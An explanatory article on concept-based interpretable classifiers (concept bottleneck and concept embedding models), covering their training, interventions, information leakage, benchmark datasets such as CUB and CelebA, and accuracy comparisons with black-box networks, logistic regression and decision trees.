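# Concept-based interpretable models compared with black-box models, decision trees and logistic regression under concept shift

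## Concepts, and the kinds of model being compared

A concept-based model is a classifier that first predicts concepts, which are properties of the input that a person can name and check, and then predicts the answer from those concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with skin cancer in *Measuring What Matters*. The model would first infer whether a skin image shows dots or streaks, which clinicians look for in screening, and then predict melanoma from those findings. A clinician can check whether the streaks are really there and whether they push the prediction in a medically sensible direction, neither of which is possible with a network that predicts melanoma directly from pixels.

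Much of the interest in these models comes from the hope that they can be this transparent without losing much accuracy. That hope is hardest to assess under shift, when the data a model is used on differ from its training data. In a well-known test, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, trained logistic regression and decision trees on one set of concepts about faces and tested them on a set that only partly matched. Both did little better than guessing, while the team's own concept-based model still worked. The interpretation of this result depends on how each model uses its concepts and how researchers measure performance.

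### From image to concepts to label

Suppose the input is a photograph of a bird, and the concepts include "white wings" and "long beak". The first part of the model, the concept encoder, is a neural network that turns the pixels into one number per concept, say 0.95 for "white wings" and 0.10 for "long beak". Each number is a truth degree: it runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how strongly the model treats the concept as present. The second part, the label predictor, takes the truth degrees and outputs a species. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who revisited this older design with modern neural networks, write x for the photograph, g for the encoder and f for the label predictor, so that the prediction is

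ŷ = f(g(x)).

The encoder first computes an unrestricted score z for each concept. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12.

The encoder remains hard to read. A person can look at the bird and check whether "white wings" is correct, but cannot follow how the encoder got 0.95 from the pixels. The only part of the model that might be readable is the label predictor, which can be a logistic regression or a decision tree.

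### Logistic regression and decision trees

Barbiero and colleagues use the toy problem of identifying a banana from three concepts, "soft", "round" and "yellow". A similar small table, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, is enough to show how both methods work.

| Item | Soft | Round | Yellow | Banana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe banana | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Firm banana | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Yellow apple | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
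| Cucumber | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Ripe plum | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Logistic regression multiplies each concept by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through the sigmoid. Training consists of finding weights that fit the examples. For this table, the following weights would do:

z = −2 + 0·soft − 4·round + 4·yellow.

Both bananas get z = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The apple and the cucumber get z = −2, a probability of 0.12, and the plum gets z = −6, a probability close to zero. The formula also accepts truth degrees between 0 and 1. If the encoder outputs 0.1 for "round" and 0.9 for "yellow", z is 1.2 and the probability of a banana is 0.77. With many possible labels, such as bird species, the model computes one weighted sum per label and converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

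A decision tree replaces the sum with a sequence of yes/no splits. For the table above, the first split could test whether the truth degree of "yellow" is above 0.5. If not, the answer is "not a banana". If so, a second split on "round" separates the apple from the bananas. The tree never uses "soft", which also has zero weight in the regression.

People call both logistic regression and decision trees interpretable because the whole calculation is visible in terms they already understand. The regression weights show how much yellowness counts for a banana and how much roundness counts against it. The path through a tree gives the reason for a prediction, such as "yellow and not round, therefore a banana". In logistic regression, a concept adds the same amount to the sum whatever the other concepts are, so no choice of weights captures a rule like "yellow or round, but not both". A tree captures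 this rule easily by splitting on one concept and then splitting each branch on the other.

This readability depends on the inputs as much as on the method. A person can understand a split on "yellow" but not a split on the seventeenth number in an unlabeled list. Barbiero and colleagues therefore count logistic regression and decision trees as interpretable only when their inputs are truth degrees, and they use those versions as the interpretable baselines in their comparison.

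### Black boxes, and the case against explaining them

The term "black box" commonly means either a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Only the first meaning matters here. The standard example is a deep neural network, which passes the input through many layers. Each layer recombines the numbers from the layer before, and these intermediate numbers generally have no names. Koh and colleagues use such a network as their control, training it to predict the species directly from the photograph without concept labels.

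XGBoost, the black box in Barbiero and colleagues' comparison, is also hard to interpret, because each prediction depends on many small trees, though a person could read any one of them. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes how the system adds trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce the error that the earlier ones leave. Each tree assigns the example a numerical score, and the prediction is the sum of the scores. Each split also has a default branch for examples in which the relevant value is missing. The approach has been very successful on tabular data. Of 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published in 2015, 17 used XGBoost.

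By the late 2010s, a common way to explain a black-box model was to train a second, simpler model. Rudin objected that such an explanation cannot be fully faithful, since a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should instead be made with models that are interpretable from the start, and added that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features.

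Pixels are not meaningful features in this sense, and concept encoders can be seen as an attempt to supply features that are. But a model with an interpretable form can still be too large for a person to take in. Rudin notes that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. Koh and colleagues' label predictor for birds is a single layer of logistic regression, yet with 112 concepts and 200 species it has 22,400 weights. A user can read the few weights that mattered most for one prediction, but can hardly take in the whole model.

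### Linear probes and zero-shot CLIP

A linear probe, another common point of comparison, is a linear classifier fitted to the internal values of a network while the network stays unchanged. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted probes to different layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to predict the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they list, so the network was gradually transforming the image into a form from which a weighted sum could predict the category more accurately.

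A probe can also be trained to predict concepts. Koh and colleagues probed their ordinary bird network for the 112 concepts and got about 9% of them wrong, against about 3% for networks that had learned the concepts directly. The error rate makes the probe look better than it is, because most concepts are absent from most birds, so guessing "absent" is usually right. On the F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "absent" answers, the probe reached 0.77 against 0.92. Koh and colleagues also point out that even a successful probe can show that the network contains information about wing color without showing that the prediction depends on that information.

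CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each network turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). Training pulls the vectors of matching images and texts together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with those of phrases such as "A photo of a robin" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labeled examples from the task. Mathematically, it is a form of logistic regression in which the text network supplies the weights, but the inputs are unnamed numbers, so it is still a black box.

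In 2021, zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower on most datasets than a linear probe trained on CLIP's own image vectors. Fitting a probe to ImageNet raised accuracy there by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered average accuracy on seven collections of images from other sources. The result of comparing a concept-based model with "CLIP" can therefore depend on whether the researchers used the zero-shot version or the linear probe.

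The phrases can name attributes as well as classes. *VL-Taboo* (2022) describes using models of this type to judge which attributes are visible in an animal photograph, by keeping those whose text is similar enough to the image. This takes less work than having people label the concepts, but any mistakes in the similarity scores carry over into the labels.

### The datasets

Labeling concepts by hand takes a lot of work, since annotators must judge every concept separately, and research has concentrated on a few datasets that already have these labels. Skirzyński and colleagues found that of 123 papers on concept models published since 2020, 72 used CUB, 22 used AwA2 and 21 used CelebA.

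*Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) provides 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labelled with 312 yes/no attributes. Each label came from a single crowdworker without birding expertise, and workers did not always agree on, say, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left the 112 concepts that many later papers use. As a result, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, even when males and females look different or a branch hides the wing. Wah and colleagues also warn that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on part of the test set.

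CelebA consists of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no attributes each, such as "Smiling", "Eyeglasses" and "Heavy Makeup". Liu, Luo and colleagues created the dataset and had a professional company label it, as they describe in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) reports that it contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Studies of concept models typically treat some of the attributes as concepts and predict others from them, so the researcher chooses the task. Many attributes are also correlated. Liu and colleagues found a high correlation between "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup", for example. Barbiero and colleagues relied on such correlations when they used CelebA for their test with mismatched concepts.

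AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, labelled with 85 attributes. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), which introduced the dataset, assigns attributes to each class rather than each image, so a photograph of a polar bear's head has the same attribute labels as one of the whole animal.

None of the three datasets was created for concept models. Skirzyński and colleagues find that all three have noisy labels and that correcting a concept in them has no practical consequence, since it matters little whether a model detects that a celebrity is smiling. They add that a poor result on such data may reflect the labels as much as the model.

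### Accuracy and ROC AUC

Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the model's top answer is correct. Whether an accuracy is good depends on the task, because uniform guessing scores 0.5% on 200 bird species and 50% on a yes/no question. Common classes can also dominate the average. AwA2 has 1,645 images of horses and 100 of moles, so *Zero-Shot Learning* computes accuracy for each class and then averages across classes. This change alone lowered one method's reported result from 84.7% to 82.0% on the older version of that dataset.

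Barbiero and colleagues report a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC), averaged over five training runs. A yes/no classifier usually outputs a score, which counts as a "yes" if it is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area beneath it. The AUC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half.

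Suppose two bananas score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other items score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The banana scores higher in five of the six pairs of a banana and a non-banana, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only 60%, because the second banana scores below the threshold and one of the other items scores above it.

A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1. Scores unrelated to the answer put the banana first in half of the pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.5. A model that assigns every example the same score also gets 0.5. These values don't depend on how rare the positives are. If one item in ten is a banana, a model that always answers "no" is 90% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5. However, AUC can miss some failures when data shift. If every score drops by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, even though most of the previously correct answers may now be wrong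 if the threshold is fixed.

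## Concept bottleneck models: predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a concept-based model whose label predictor receives only the predicted concepts, as one number for each concept. In Koh and colleagues' bird network, the encoder reduced each photograph of 299 by 299 pixels to 112 numbers. If the concepts leave out something that the label depends on, the label predictor has no other way to get it. Concept embedding models try to solve this problem.

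### Converting an ordinary network

Almost any neural network can become a concept bottleneck model if its training examples have concept labels. The designer chooses one layer and resizes it to k units, one per concept. For birds, Koh and colleagues used the layer just before the final one. Resizing alone would leave the units holding unnamed numbers, so the designer also adds a concept loss, a penalty that grows as each unit's output moves away from its concept's label.

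For a yes/no concept, the usual penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If a bird has white wings and the model gives that concept a truth degree of 0.95, the penalty is 0.05. At a truth degree of 0.10, it is 2.30. Only about one in ten concept labels in CUB is positive, so Koh and colleagues gave the positive ones extra weight to keep the encoder from mostly predicting "absent". The model needs concept labels only during training and afterwards predicts from the image alone.

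### Independent, sequential and joint training

Let c be the true concept labels of an image, L_C the concept loss summed over all k concepts, and L_Y the loss on the final label y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts.

Independent training fits the encoder and the label predictor separately. The encoder minimizes the sum of L_C(g(x), c) over the training images, and the label predictor minimizes the sum of L_Y(f(c), y). The label predictor therefore learns from correct concepts but receives the encoder's imperfect predictions at test time.

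Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, keeps it fixed, and then minimizes the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y). Because the label predictor trains on predicted concepts, it can learn to rely less on a concept that the encoder often gets wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) presents sequential training as a compromise, since it removes the mismatch between training and testing but the label loss still does not affect the encoder.

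Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing the sum of

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c).

The weight λ sets how much accuracy on the concepts matters relative to accuracy on the label. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a layer of k unnamed units. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, the encoder's concept predictions can deviate slightly from the annotated concepts if that helps to predict the label.

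Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for birds. L_C sums over 112 concepts, so even with this small weight, the concepts together count about as much as the label. In their other task, grading knee x-rays with ten concepts, the same value was too low. The units matched their concepts so poorly that replacing their predictions with the true concept values made the final answer slightly worse. Koh and colleagues therefore used λ = 1 for that task.

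### Hard, soft and logit bottlenecks

Models also pass concepts to the label predictor in different forms. A soft bottleneck passes on the truth degrees. A hard bottleneck passes on only 0 or 1, typically by rounding the truth degrees, so the label predictor cannot distinguish 0.55 from 0.99. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, call these two versions "fuzzy" and "Boolean". A logit bottleneck passes on the logits, the unrestricted scores z that the sigmoid would turn into truth degrees.

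Rounding makes training through the bottleneck difficult. A small change in z usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which way to adjust the encoder. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a common workaround, the straight-through estimator, which rounds when making a prediction but substitutes an approximate signal when updating the encoder.

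Hard bottlenecks discard the encoder's confidence, which limits leakage but can reduce accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compared hard and soft models and found only a small reduction. On CUB, the hard model classified 67.3% of test images correctly and the soft model 67.5%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the figures were 38.0% and 39.3%.

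Koh and colleagues used logits for their sequential and joint bird models. When they retrained the joint model with truth degrees instead, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. In principle, the sigmoid loses no information, because it maps each logit to a different truth degree. Koh and colleagues guess that squeezing the logits into a narrow range makes training harder.

### How an intervention works

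In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept with its correct value, and the model recomputes the label. The banana formula from the previous section can serve as the label predictor:

z = −2 + 0·soft − 4·round + 4·yellow.

Suppose someone photographs a banana from one end, and the encoder outputs 0.7 for "round" and 0.9 for "yellow". Then z = −2 − 2.8 + 3.6 = −1.2, which gives a probability of 0.23, so the model predicts "not a banana". A person looks at the photograph and corrects "round" to 0. This changes z to −2 + 3.6 = 1.6, which raises the probability to 0.83 and changes the prediction to "banana". The encoder and the weights don't change. With a hard bottleneck, the same correction would move z from −2 to 2.

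Correcting a concept is more awkward with a logit bottleneck, because no finite score corresponds to a truth degree of exactly 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues instead set the score to the 95th percentile of the encoder's scores on the training images to mark a concept as present, and to the 5th percentile to mark it as absent. If 95% of training images score below 3 for "white wings", marking the concept as present sets its score to 3, which corresponds to a truth degree of 0.95. They acknowledge that the choice of percentile is arbitrary. It could work poorly for rare concepts, since even the 95th percentile may be a low score when hardly any training images show the concept.

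They also corrected related bird concepts together. A person who names the wing color sets the values of "red wings", "black wings" and every other wing-color concept at once, so one answer can change several inputs to the label predictor.

In a standard bottleneck model, correcting one concept leaves the predictions for all the others unchanged. For example, birds with a black crown usually have a black throat too, but correcting the crown prediction does not change the throat prediction. Park's model instead learns a set of typical concept combinations. After a correction, the model raises the probability of the combinations that agree with the correction and updates the remaining concepts accordingly.

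Users can also intervene to explore "what if" questions. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, changing the size of a black bird with a black beak from "medium" to "large" may change the prediction from "crow" to "raven". The result shows how the model behaves, but not necessarily cause and effect in the world. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling could help a model recognize arthritis, and that correcting the model's value for swelling could improve its prediction, even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

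### The 2020 comparison with end-to-end networks

Koh and colleagues tested the three training schemes on CUB and on 36,369 knee x-ray observations. In the x-ray task, the model predicts the severity of a patient's osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that describe features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Error on this task is measured by the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades. For the bird task, CUB, the error is the share of wrong answers. They used the standard network as an end-to-end control and measured its concept errors with linear probes.

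| Model | X-ray grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | X-ray concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

On the x-rays, the joint and sequential bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the standard network, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. X-ray grading is a favorable case for these models because radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade. The label predictor was a small three-layer neural network, which is harder to interpret than a logistic regression, although a single linear layer gave similar accuracy.

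On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the independent model's was 6.5 points higher. Removing the narrow layer from the standard network barely changed its error (17.3%), so the small number of units does not explain the gap. A network that predicted the concepts alongside the species, without having to base the species on them, had the lowest error, at 16.2%. Learning the concepts therefore seems to have reduced error, and forcing the prediction to go through them seems to have increased it. However, correcting a concept in the network that predicts both side by side has no effect on the species it predicts.

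The concept errors on CUB are low partly because a majority vote gave all birds of a species the same concept labels. An encoder that recognizes a crow by its head can get "black wings" right without any information from the wings, so the 3.1% error is weaker evidence than it seems that the encoder detects each feature separately. In the x-ray data, by contrast, two knees with the same grade could have different concept labels.

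### Getting concepts from a pretrained model

Few datasets have concept labels, so later researchers looked for ways to do without them. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) starts from a trained network and leaves it unchanged. The network turns an image x into a vector h(x), and the method needs a direction v in the same space for each concept. One way to find the direction for "stripes" is to collect 50 images with stripes and 50 without, possibly from a different dataset, and fit a linear classifier that separates their vectors. If the network is CLIP's image encoder, v can instead be the vector that CLIP's text encoder produces for the word "stripes", which requires no labeled images.

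The concept's score is then h(x)·v / ‖v‖², which measures how far the image vector extends in the direction of v. These scores can be any number, so they are not truth degrees. A sparse linear model, in which most weights are zero, predicts the label from the scores. On CIFAR-100, this model reached 52.0% accuracy with concepts from labeled images and 60.0% with concepts from CLIP's text encoder, against 70.1% for the original model. A hybrid version adds a second predictor that works directly from h(x), and it raised accuracy to 68.0% and 69.1%, respectively. This predictor is a side channel, because it lets information reach the label without passing through the concepts.

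Label-free models automate the choice of concepts as well. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 which features are important for recognizing each class. They filtered out concepts that were too long, too similar to a class name or another concept, or barely present in the training images according to CLIP. They then trained a linear layer on top of an existing image network so that each output rises and falls with CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's text. Because CLIP only provides the training targets, the image network can be of any kind. The last step is again a sparse linear label predictor, with about 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

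This worked at a much larger scale than hand labeling allows. With 4,505 concepts, the model reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.1% for the standard network. On CUB, it used none of the human concept labels and reached 74.3%, against 76.7% for the standard network.

The concept scores may not mean what their names suggest. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared automatic concept labels with human ones. They measured precision, the share of positive labels that are right, and recall, the share of actual positives found. On CUB, CLIP had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.58, while Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a text description, had 0.97 and 0.90. On CelebA, Grounding DINO fell to 0.56 and 0.54, so good labels on one dataset do not guarantee good labels on another.

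A concept bottleneck model can score well on the final task even when its concepts are meaningless. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) explain that a linear concept layer followed by a linear label predictor amounts to a single linear step, so the whole model can behave like an ordinary linear probe. They built such a model with random strings of letters as its "concepts", and it still scored above 85% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. When they made the concept layer non-linear, meaningless concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. With relevant concepts, and with training that partly imitated a linear probe, the non-linear model reached 85.5%, against 91.3% for the probe. With a stronger image network, the gap shrank to half a point (96.1% against 96.6%).

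In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the images that define a concept look different from those in the task. The task was to classify pictures of single objects by shape, color and texture, but the team learned these concepts from abstract patterns. The concept scores were 98% accurate on the patterns and only 77% accurate on the objects. A label predictor trained on these faulty scores still classified every object correctly. When the team replaced it with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%.

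## Concept embedding models: a vector for each concept

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of the single number that a concept bottleneck model uses. The extra numbers help the model predict labels that the named concepts do not fully determine. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the design in 2022 and tested it on three small artificial datasets (Dot, XOR and Trigonometry) where the exact relation between concepts and label is known.

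### When the concepts leave something out

Each example in Dot comes from two random arrows in the plane, v₁ and v₂. The label is 1 if the angle between them is below 90 degrees, which is the case when their dot product v₁·v₂ is positive. The first concept is present if v₁ points broadly toward (1, 1), and the second if v₂ points broadly toward (−1, −1), where "broadly" again means within 90 degrees. The model receives the coordinates of v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, which are enough to recover both arrows. Consider two examples:

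| v₁ | v₂ | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | v₁·v₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | 1 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

A predictor that receives only the concept values gets (1, 0) both times. It has to give the same answer to both examples, so one answer will be wrong. This applies equally to a logistic regression, a decision tree and a neural network of any size. The best that any of them can do is to choose the likelier label for each combination of concepts c, which gives an accuracy of

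Σ P(c) · max P(y|c),

where the sum runs over the combinations and the maximum over the labels y. For Dot, this comes to 75%. The two concept values show whether the arrows lie on the same side of the line at right angles to (1, 1). Two random arrows on the same side are less than 90 degrees apart three times out of four, and two arrows on opposite sides only one time out of four.

Concepts are complete when they hold all the information in the input needed to predict the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives this condition as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the input X reduces uncertainty about the label Y when the concepts C are already known. In Dot it is well above zero, because the label can be determined from the input but not from the concepts alone.

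The idea comes from research on explaining existing networks. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed scoring a set of concepts by how accurate a network remains when it has only the concept scores. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the same score can also measure how well concepts predict a dataset's own labels, independently of any network.

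### Complete concepts that logistic regression cannot use

In XOR, the input is a pair of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each concept states whether one of them is above 0.5. The label is 1 if exactly one concept is present. These concepts are complete, but this is the "one or the other, but not both" kind of rule that logistic regression cannot capture. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, it would need

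b < 0,  b + w₁ > 0,  b + w₂ > 0,  b + w₁ + w₂ < 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0, and adding the first and last gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ < 0, so no weights can satisfy both.

A decision tree of depth two can capture the rule, but it can be hard to find when there are many irrelevant concepts. The usual training method picks each split for its immediate benefit, and *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) points out that the first split in an XOR problem does not change the class proportions. A relevant concept therefore looks no more useful than an irrelevant one.

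In the 2022 experiments, bottleneck models with one number per concept scored about 51% on XOR and 48% on Dot, for different reasons. All these models ended in a single linear layer, which cannot represent XOR, so a better label predictor would have been enough on that task. On Dot, a better predictor could reach only about 75% from the concept values. Reaching 75% also requires an XOR-like rule, because label 1 is more likely when exactly one concept is present, so the linear models stayed near 50%.

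These limits apply to concept values of 0 and 1. Truth degrees can contain more information, as results on Trigonometry show. Each example comes from three hidden random numbers, and each concept is whether one of them is positive. The label is 1 if the first two numbers add up to more than zero. When their signs differ, either label is equally likely given the signs alone, so the best guess is again right 75% of the time overall. A hard bottleneck scored 77.8% on a test set of only 600 examples, and a soft bottleneck scored 98.4%. A truth degree of 0.9 can indicate a larger hidden number than one of 0.6, so the soft bottleneck could pass on sizes as well as signs, which is a form of leakage.

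### How complete are real concept sets?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, because labels are expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. The 2022 CelebA task imitates this. Its classes are the 256 combinations of the eight attributes most evenly split between present and absent, but the models are given concept labels for only six of the eight, so knowing all six still leaves four possible classes.

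For CUB, they treated the 112 bird concepts as complete. This is reasonable for the class-level labels, which list the typical features of each species, but much less so for the per-image labels, which record the features visible in a particular photograph. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the two kinds of label agree for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Of the classifiers trained in that study to predict the species from the per-image labels, the best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time.

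An image model could exceed this figure because the per-image labels contain mistakes and because it may detect gradations that a yes/no label omits. But CUB models commonly exceed 70%, so much of their accuracy probably comes from information the annotators did not record. Saralajew and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences in CUB accuracy.

### Two vectors and a mixture

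A concept embedding model starts with a neural network that turns the input x into a hidden vector h. For each concept i, two small layers then turn h into two vectors of m numbers each. The vector cᵢ⁺ represents the concept as present, and cᵢ⁻ represents it as absent:

cᵢ⁺ = a(Wᵢ⁺h + bᵢ⁺)  and  cᵢ⁻ = a(Wᵢ⁻h + bᵢ⁻).

Training sets the weights W and the constants b. The function a leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones toward zero. Because both vectors depend on h, two photographs of birds with white wings generally get different vectors for "white wings".

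A scoring function then computes the concept's truth degree from the two vectors placed end to end:

pᵢ = σ(Wₛ[cᵢ⁺, cᵢ⁻] + bₛ).

All concepts share the same Wₛ and bₛ, which keeps the number of weights down. The truth degree determines how the model mixes the two vectors into one, the concept embedding:

ĉᵢ = pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻.

Finally, the model concatenates the embeddings of all k concepts, and a linear layer predicts the label from the resulting k·m numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used m = 16 for CUB, so the 112 concepts produce 1,792 numbers. CUB has 200 species, so the linear layer has 358,400 weights, sixteen times as many as with one number per concept.

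The whole model trains jointly, by minimizing the average of

L_task + α·L_concept.

L_task is the loss on the label, and L_concept is the loss on the truth degrees. The weight α corresponds to λ in a jointly trained bottleneck model. It was 5 for CUB and 1 for the other datasets.

### A worked example

Take the banana photographed from one end, which a model mistook for a round object. Suppose that each vector has two numbers and that the model computes the following for "round":

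c⁺ = (2, 1),  c⁻ = (0, 2),  p = 0.7.

The embedding is 0.7·(2, 1) + 0.3·(0, 2) = (1.4, 1.3). Suppose also that the label predictor for "banana" gives these two numbers the weights −2 and 1, and that the other concepts and the constant contribute 0.5. The score is then

z = 0.5 − 2·1.4 + 1·1.3 = −1.0,

which gives a probability of 0.27. A person now corrects "round" to absent by setting p to 0. The embedding becomes c⁻ = (0, 2), the score rises to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the probability rises to 0.92.

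In a soft bottleneck model, this correction would always put the same number, 0, into the label predictor. Here it selects c⁻, one of two vectors whose contents depend on the photograph. For another banana, c⁻ might be (0, 0.5), and the same correction would then give a score of 1.0 and a probability of 0.73.

This is also how the model exceeds the 75% limit on Dot. Both examples in the table should get truth degrees near 1 and 0, but their vectors can differ because the network computes them from the full input. The vectors could encode the exact directions of the arrows, or even the label itself.

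The embeddings are therefore a side channel, although researchers have described them differently. According to the 2022 paper, all information flows through the concepts because the concept labels supervise the whole embedding. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) lists such embeddings among the "bypass mechanisms" that let information go around the concepts. The 2025 description fits the architecture better, because the concept loss trains the vectors so that the scoring function can predict the concept from them, but does not penalize them for containing other information.

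### RandInt and the hybrid bottleneck

If the model usually mixes the two vectors during training, the label predictor rarely receives either one alone, and the vectors may not work well when a person corrects a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore added RandInt (random intervention). During training, it sets each truth degree pᵢ to the true concept value with probability 0.25, independently for each concept. For a bird image with 112 concepts, this means 28 replacements on average. At test time, the model uses its own predictions unless a person corrects them.

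When RandInt sets a concept to present, only c⁺ reaches the label predictor, so the label loss doesn't adjust c⁻. The concept loss still adjusts both vectors. On CUB, replacing concepts more often slightly lowered accuracy when no concepts were corrected but made corrections more useful, and the benefit leveled off at a replacement probability of around 0.25. RandInt helped ordinary bottleneck models only slightly on CUB and seemed to hurt them on CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete.

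The main alternative was the hybrid bottleneck, which passes the k truth degrees to the label predictor along with extra units that have no concept labels. For a fair comparison, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave it k·(m − 1) extra units, so both bottlenecks had k·m numbers. On CUB, that meant 112 truth degrees and 1,680 extra units. The extra units can compensate for missing concepts, but the label predictor can also rely mainly on them, and correcting a concept does not change them. In a concept embedding model, every number belongs to a concept's embedding, and correcting a concept changes its whole embedding.

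### Accuracy on ordinary test data

The 2022 experiments compared five kinds of model, with results averaged over five training runs. The black-box model had the same architecture as the hybrid but was trained without concept labels.

| Accuracy (%) | Black box | Hard bottleneck | Soft bottleneck | Hybrid | Concept embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
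| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

The largest gain over bottlenecks with one number per concept was on Dot. The paper's text gives this gain as up to 45 percentage points, although the reported accuracies differ by 49. Dot was designed to show the advantage of embeddings, so this result is weak evidence of how much they help on ordinary tasks. The gains on CUB and CelebA are much smaller. Embeddings added less than 10% to the training time per pass through these two datasets, and 8 to 16 numbers per concept were enough.

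*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, which introduces a variant called MixCEM for shifted inputs, repeated the comparison on more datasets. It also tested versions of CUB and AwA2 in which the models got labels for only a random 25% and 10% of the concepts, respectively. These are its results on ordinary test data, averaged over three runs:

| Accuracy (%) | Black box | Soft bottleneck | Hybrid | Concept embedding |
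|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 71.18 | 70.97 | 73.65 | 76.67 |
| CUB, 25% of concepts | 71.42 | 56.46 | 72.13 | 74.42 |
| AwA2 | 89.20 | 87.52 | 88.18 | 91.07 |
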